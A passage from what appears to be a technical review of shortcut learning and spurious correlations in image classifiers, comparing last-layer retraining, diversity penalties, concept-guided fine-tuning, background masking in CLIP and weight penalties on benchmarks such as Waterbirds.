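| 50% on matching background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
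| 100% on matching background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| All on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The networks recognised birds on grey almost equally well, however strongly the background had correlated with the label. The network in the last row is a useful control because its Waterbirds training images had no backgrounds, so it could not learn the shortcut from them. It still lost 20 points when the backgrounds appeared, so a drop on unusual images is not always a sign of a learned shortcut.

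These networks started from ImageNet pretraining, which may have provided the bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained small ResNets from scratch on collages with a simple digit in one half and a harder image in the other. When the two halves were completely correlated in training, the networks scored 0% in the worst group. A linear classifier fitted to their features on balanced images could still identify the harder half with high accuracy when that half showed another pair of digits or items of clothing. It was less accurate when the harder half showed cars and trucks, unless at least 1% of the training collages broke the correlation. Shah and colleagues had shown that networks ignore complex features when making predictions, but the networks may still have learned those features.

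Later work supports the distinction between the features a network learns and those it uses. Kirichenko and colleagues report that a follow-up by Izmailov and colleagues (2022) found features from standard training to be highly competitive with those from specialised robust training. The two papers share authors, but Rosenfeld and colleagues (2022) independently found that standard training produces good features for new domains. Qiu and colleagues (2023) removed the need for a balanced set by holding back some training images and giving more weight to those on which the network has a high loss. This method should still require some of the held-back images to break the correlation.

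Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that retraining the last layer cannot recover important information that the network discarded in earlier layers. They instead retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) shows that last-layer retraining also depends on its balanced data.

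There is less evidence for transformers. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet images and copies whose textures they had replaced. The model then relied more on shape and did better on corrupted images, but not on the paintings and toys of ImageNet-R. In a ResNet-50, training the earlier layers too had a much larger effect. When shape and texture conflicted, retraining only the last layer on the altered copies raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

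### What diversity can still add

A diversity penalty is less necessary if an ordinary network already contains the robust feature and the user has balanced labelled images. After last-layer retraining, the ResNet-50 classified at least 92.9% of every Waterbirds group correctly, while DiverseViT's best head averaged 88.0% over all groups. The networks differ too much for a fair comparison, and the DiverseViT paper does not compare its best head with a retrained last layer. Testing both methods on the same transformer, with the same labelled images, would show whether the penalty improves on retraining alone. To and colleagues' varied prototypes did narrowly beat a retrained linear layer on Waterbirds, by 91.0% to 89.0%.

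Diversity helps more when the robust feature is missing or weak, as with cars and trucks under a complete correlation. Using separately trained ResNets, Zhang and Bottou showed that more varied features can help even when labels are available, although their test involved new classes and no known spurious feature.

Diversity may also reduce the number of labels a user needs. Choosing one of four heads requires much less information than setting the weights of the 2,048 features in a ResNet-50. Kirichenko and colleagues had to add a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero, because they had few balanced images compared with the number of features. With only a few labelled images, choosing between well-separated heads might work better than retraining a whole layer, but not if every head mixes the bird with its background.

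### Text descriptions and concept masks

Someone who can describe the right feature in words may not need labelled target images at all. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, use such descriptions to change which patches a vision transformer relies on. A language model first lists visual concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. A segmentation model then finds these concepts in the training images and marks their location in a mask $S$. For each image, an attribution method distributes the class score over the patches, which gives every patch $p$ a relevance $\Phi_p$ between 0 and 1. Fine-tuning minimises

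$$-\frac{0.5}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S}\log \Phi_p \;-\; \frac{1.2}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p \notin S}\log(1-\Phi_p),$$

where $|S|$ and $|\bar S|$ are the numbers of patches inside and outside the mask. The first term raises relevance inside the mask and the second lowers it elsewhere. Another term makes the model more confident in its own predictions, which prevents a severe loss of accuracy.

The fine-tuning used only 1,500 images, three for each of 500 ImageNet classes, although Elisha and colleagues also used 30 images per class to check the concepts. Across three transformers and one convolutional network, accuracy on these classes rose by an average of 7.3 points on ImageNet-A and 6.1 on ObjectNet, which has unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. It rose by 8.0 and 6.5 points on the 500 classes left out of the fine-tuning, so the models had evidently changed in a general way instead of learning cues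 for particular classes. The gains on sketches were much smaller, as expected if the method mainly reduces reliance on backgrounds.

Most of the benefit seems to come from knowing where the object is. Using masks of the whole object raised ViT-B's accuracy on ObjectNet from 35.1% to 41.7%, while using concept masks raised it to 42.3%. On ImageNet-A, the advantage of concept masks is uncertain because the paper gives three different scores for ViT-B fine-tuned with them (27.8%, 26.1% and 24.1%), and object masks gave 24.1%.

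The main experiments include no benchmark with a known spurious feature, and the concept lists could introduce such a feature. Elisha and colleagues mention water as context that can support the label "duck". On Waterbirds, a mask that included water would teach the model to use the spurious feature.

### When masking patches helps or hurts

One can remove the background from a model's input instead of retraining the model. Zawish and Davy (2026) tested this on a CLIP ViT-L/14 in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*. Their method clusters the patches of each image to separate the object from its surroundings, blanks out the surroundings, and keeps only half the tokens. They compared it with FastV, which also drops half the tokens but chooses them by attention and blanks nothing out.

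| Worst-group accuracy | Unmodified | Background masked | FastV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.8% | 67.3% | 59.3% |
| UrbanCars | 22.8% | 40.3% | 26.2% |
| CelebA | 79.6% | 64.7% | 75.6% |
| MetaShift | 86.7% | 52.2% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet-9 | 87.5% | 26.3% | 85.3% |

Masking helped on two of these datasets and seriously hurt performance on the other three. It seems unlikely to help on CelebA, where the spurious feature is part of the person. On Waterbirds, dropping tokens based on attention alone achieved about half the gain.

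Text was a poor guide to the relevant patches. When Zawish and Davy kept the patches most similar to a general description such as "a photo of a bird", worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 18.5%. The background patches matched the description better than the bird did. Zawish and Davy suggest that birds vary more in CLIP's training images than their surroundings do, so CLIP links the words more closely to the surroundings.

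They turned this observation into a test of whether to mask. The test favours masking if the background's average similarity to the text is higher than the object's. It was right on seven of eight datasets, and the probability of doing at least that well by chance is 3.5%. One of the seven was a tie, with 0% worst-group accuracy both before and after masking, and excluding it raises the probability to 6.3%. Across six CLIP models, the test was right in 31 of 48 cases. Using it to decide when to mask gave an average worst-group accuracy of 49.4%, slightly below the 51.1% from always using FastV.

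The test also seems to depend on knowing where the spurious feature is. On datasets where Zawish and Davy expected it to be in the background, they treated the cluster least similar to the text as the object, and they reversed this rule for datasets such as CelebA. If their code follows this description, the choice of rule largely determines whether the result is positive or negative, so the result partly reflects what they already knew.

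### When penalties cannot identify the shortcut

Without information about which feature is spurious, a penalty can favour the wrong one. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) analyses penalties on the weights of a linear model whose inputs are causes of the label known to the user, unknown causes, and shortcuts. The two simplest penalties, on the absolute and squared weights, apply only to the unknown causes and the shortcuts, which the model cannot distinguish.

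For example, suppose the label is $y = u_1 + u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are unknown causes, and a shortcut $s$ equals $u_1 + u_2$ throughout training. A model can predict perfectly by giving weight 1 to each cause or weight 1 to the shortcut. The sum of absolute weights is 2 for the causes and 1 for the shortcut, so penalising this sum selects the shortcut. Penalising the sum of squared weights spreads the weight, giving $\tfrac13$ to each cause and $\tfrac23$ to the shortcut. Both penalties therefore select a model that will fail when $s$ becomes random.

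In experiments with synthetic data, the penalties worked when the shortcut correlated only with known causes. When it correlated with unknown causes or directly with the label, the only penalty that worked was one that penalises a feature's weight more heavily the smaller its estimated causal effect is. But Hong and colleagues had supplied an estimate close to zero for the shortcut's effect, so the method did not have to identify the shortcut itself. In a small neural network, even shortcuts that correlated only with known causes became difficult to suppress. On a language dataset, penalties strong enough to suppress the shortcut also made the predictions worse.

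Hong and colleagues' result helps to explain why last-layer retraining works, although they did not study diversity penalties or transformers. Kirichenko and colleagues use the same penalty on the absolute values of the weights that selects the shortcut in the example above, but they fit the new layer to balanced images. In these images the background no longer predicts the type of bird, so giving it weight increases the penalty without improving the fit.
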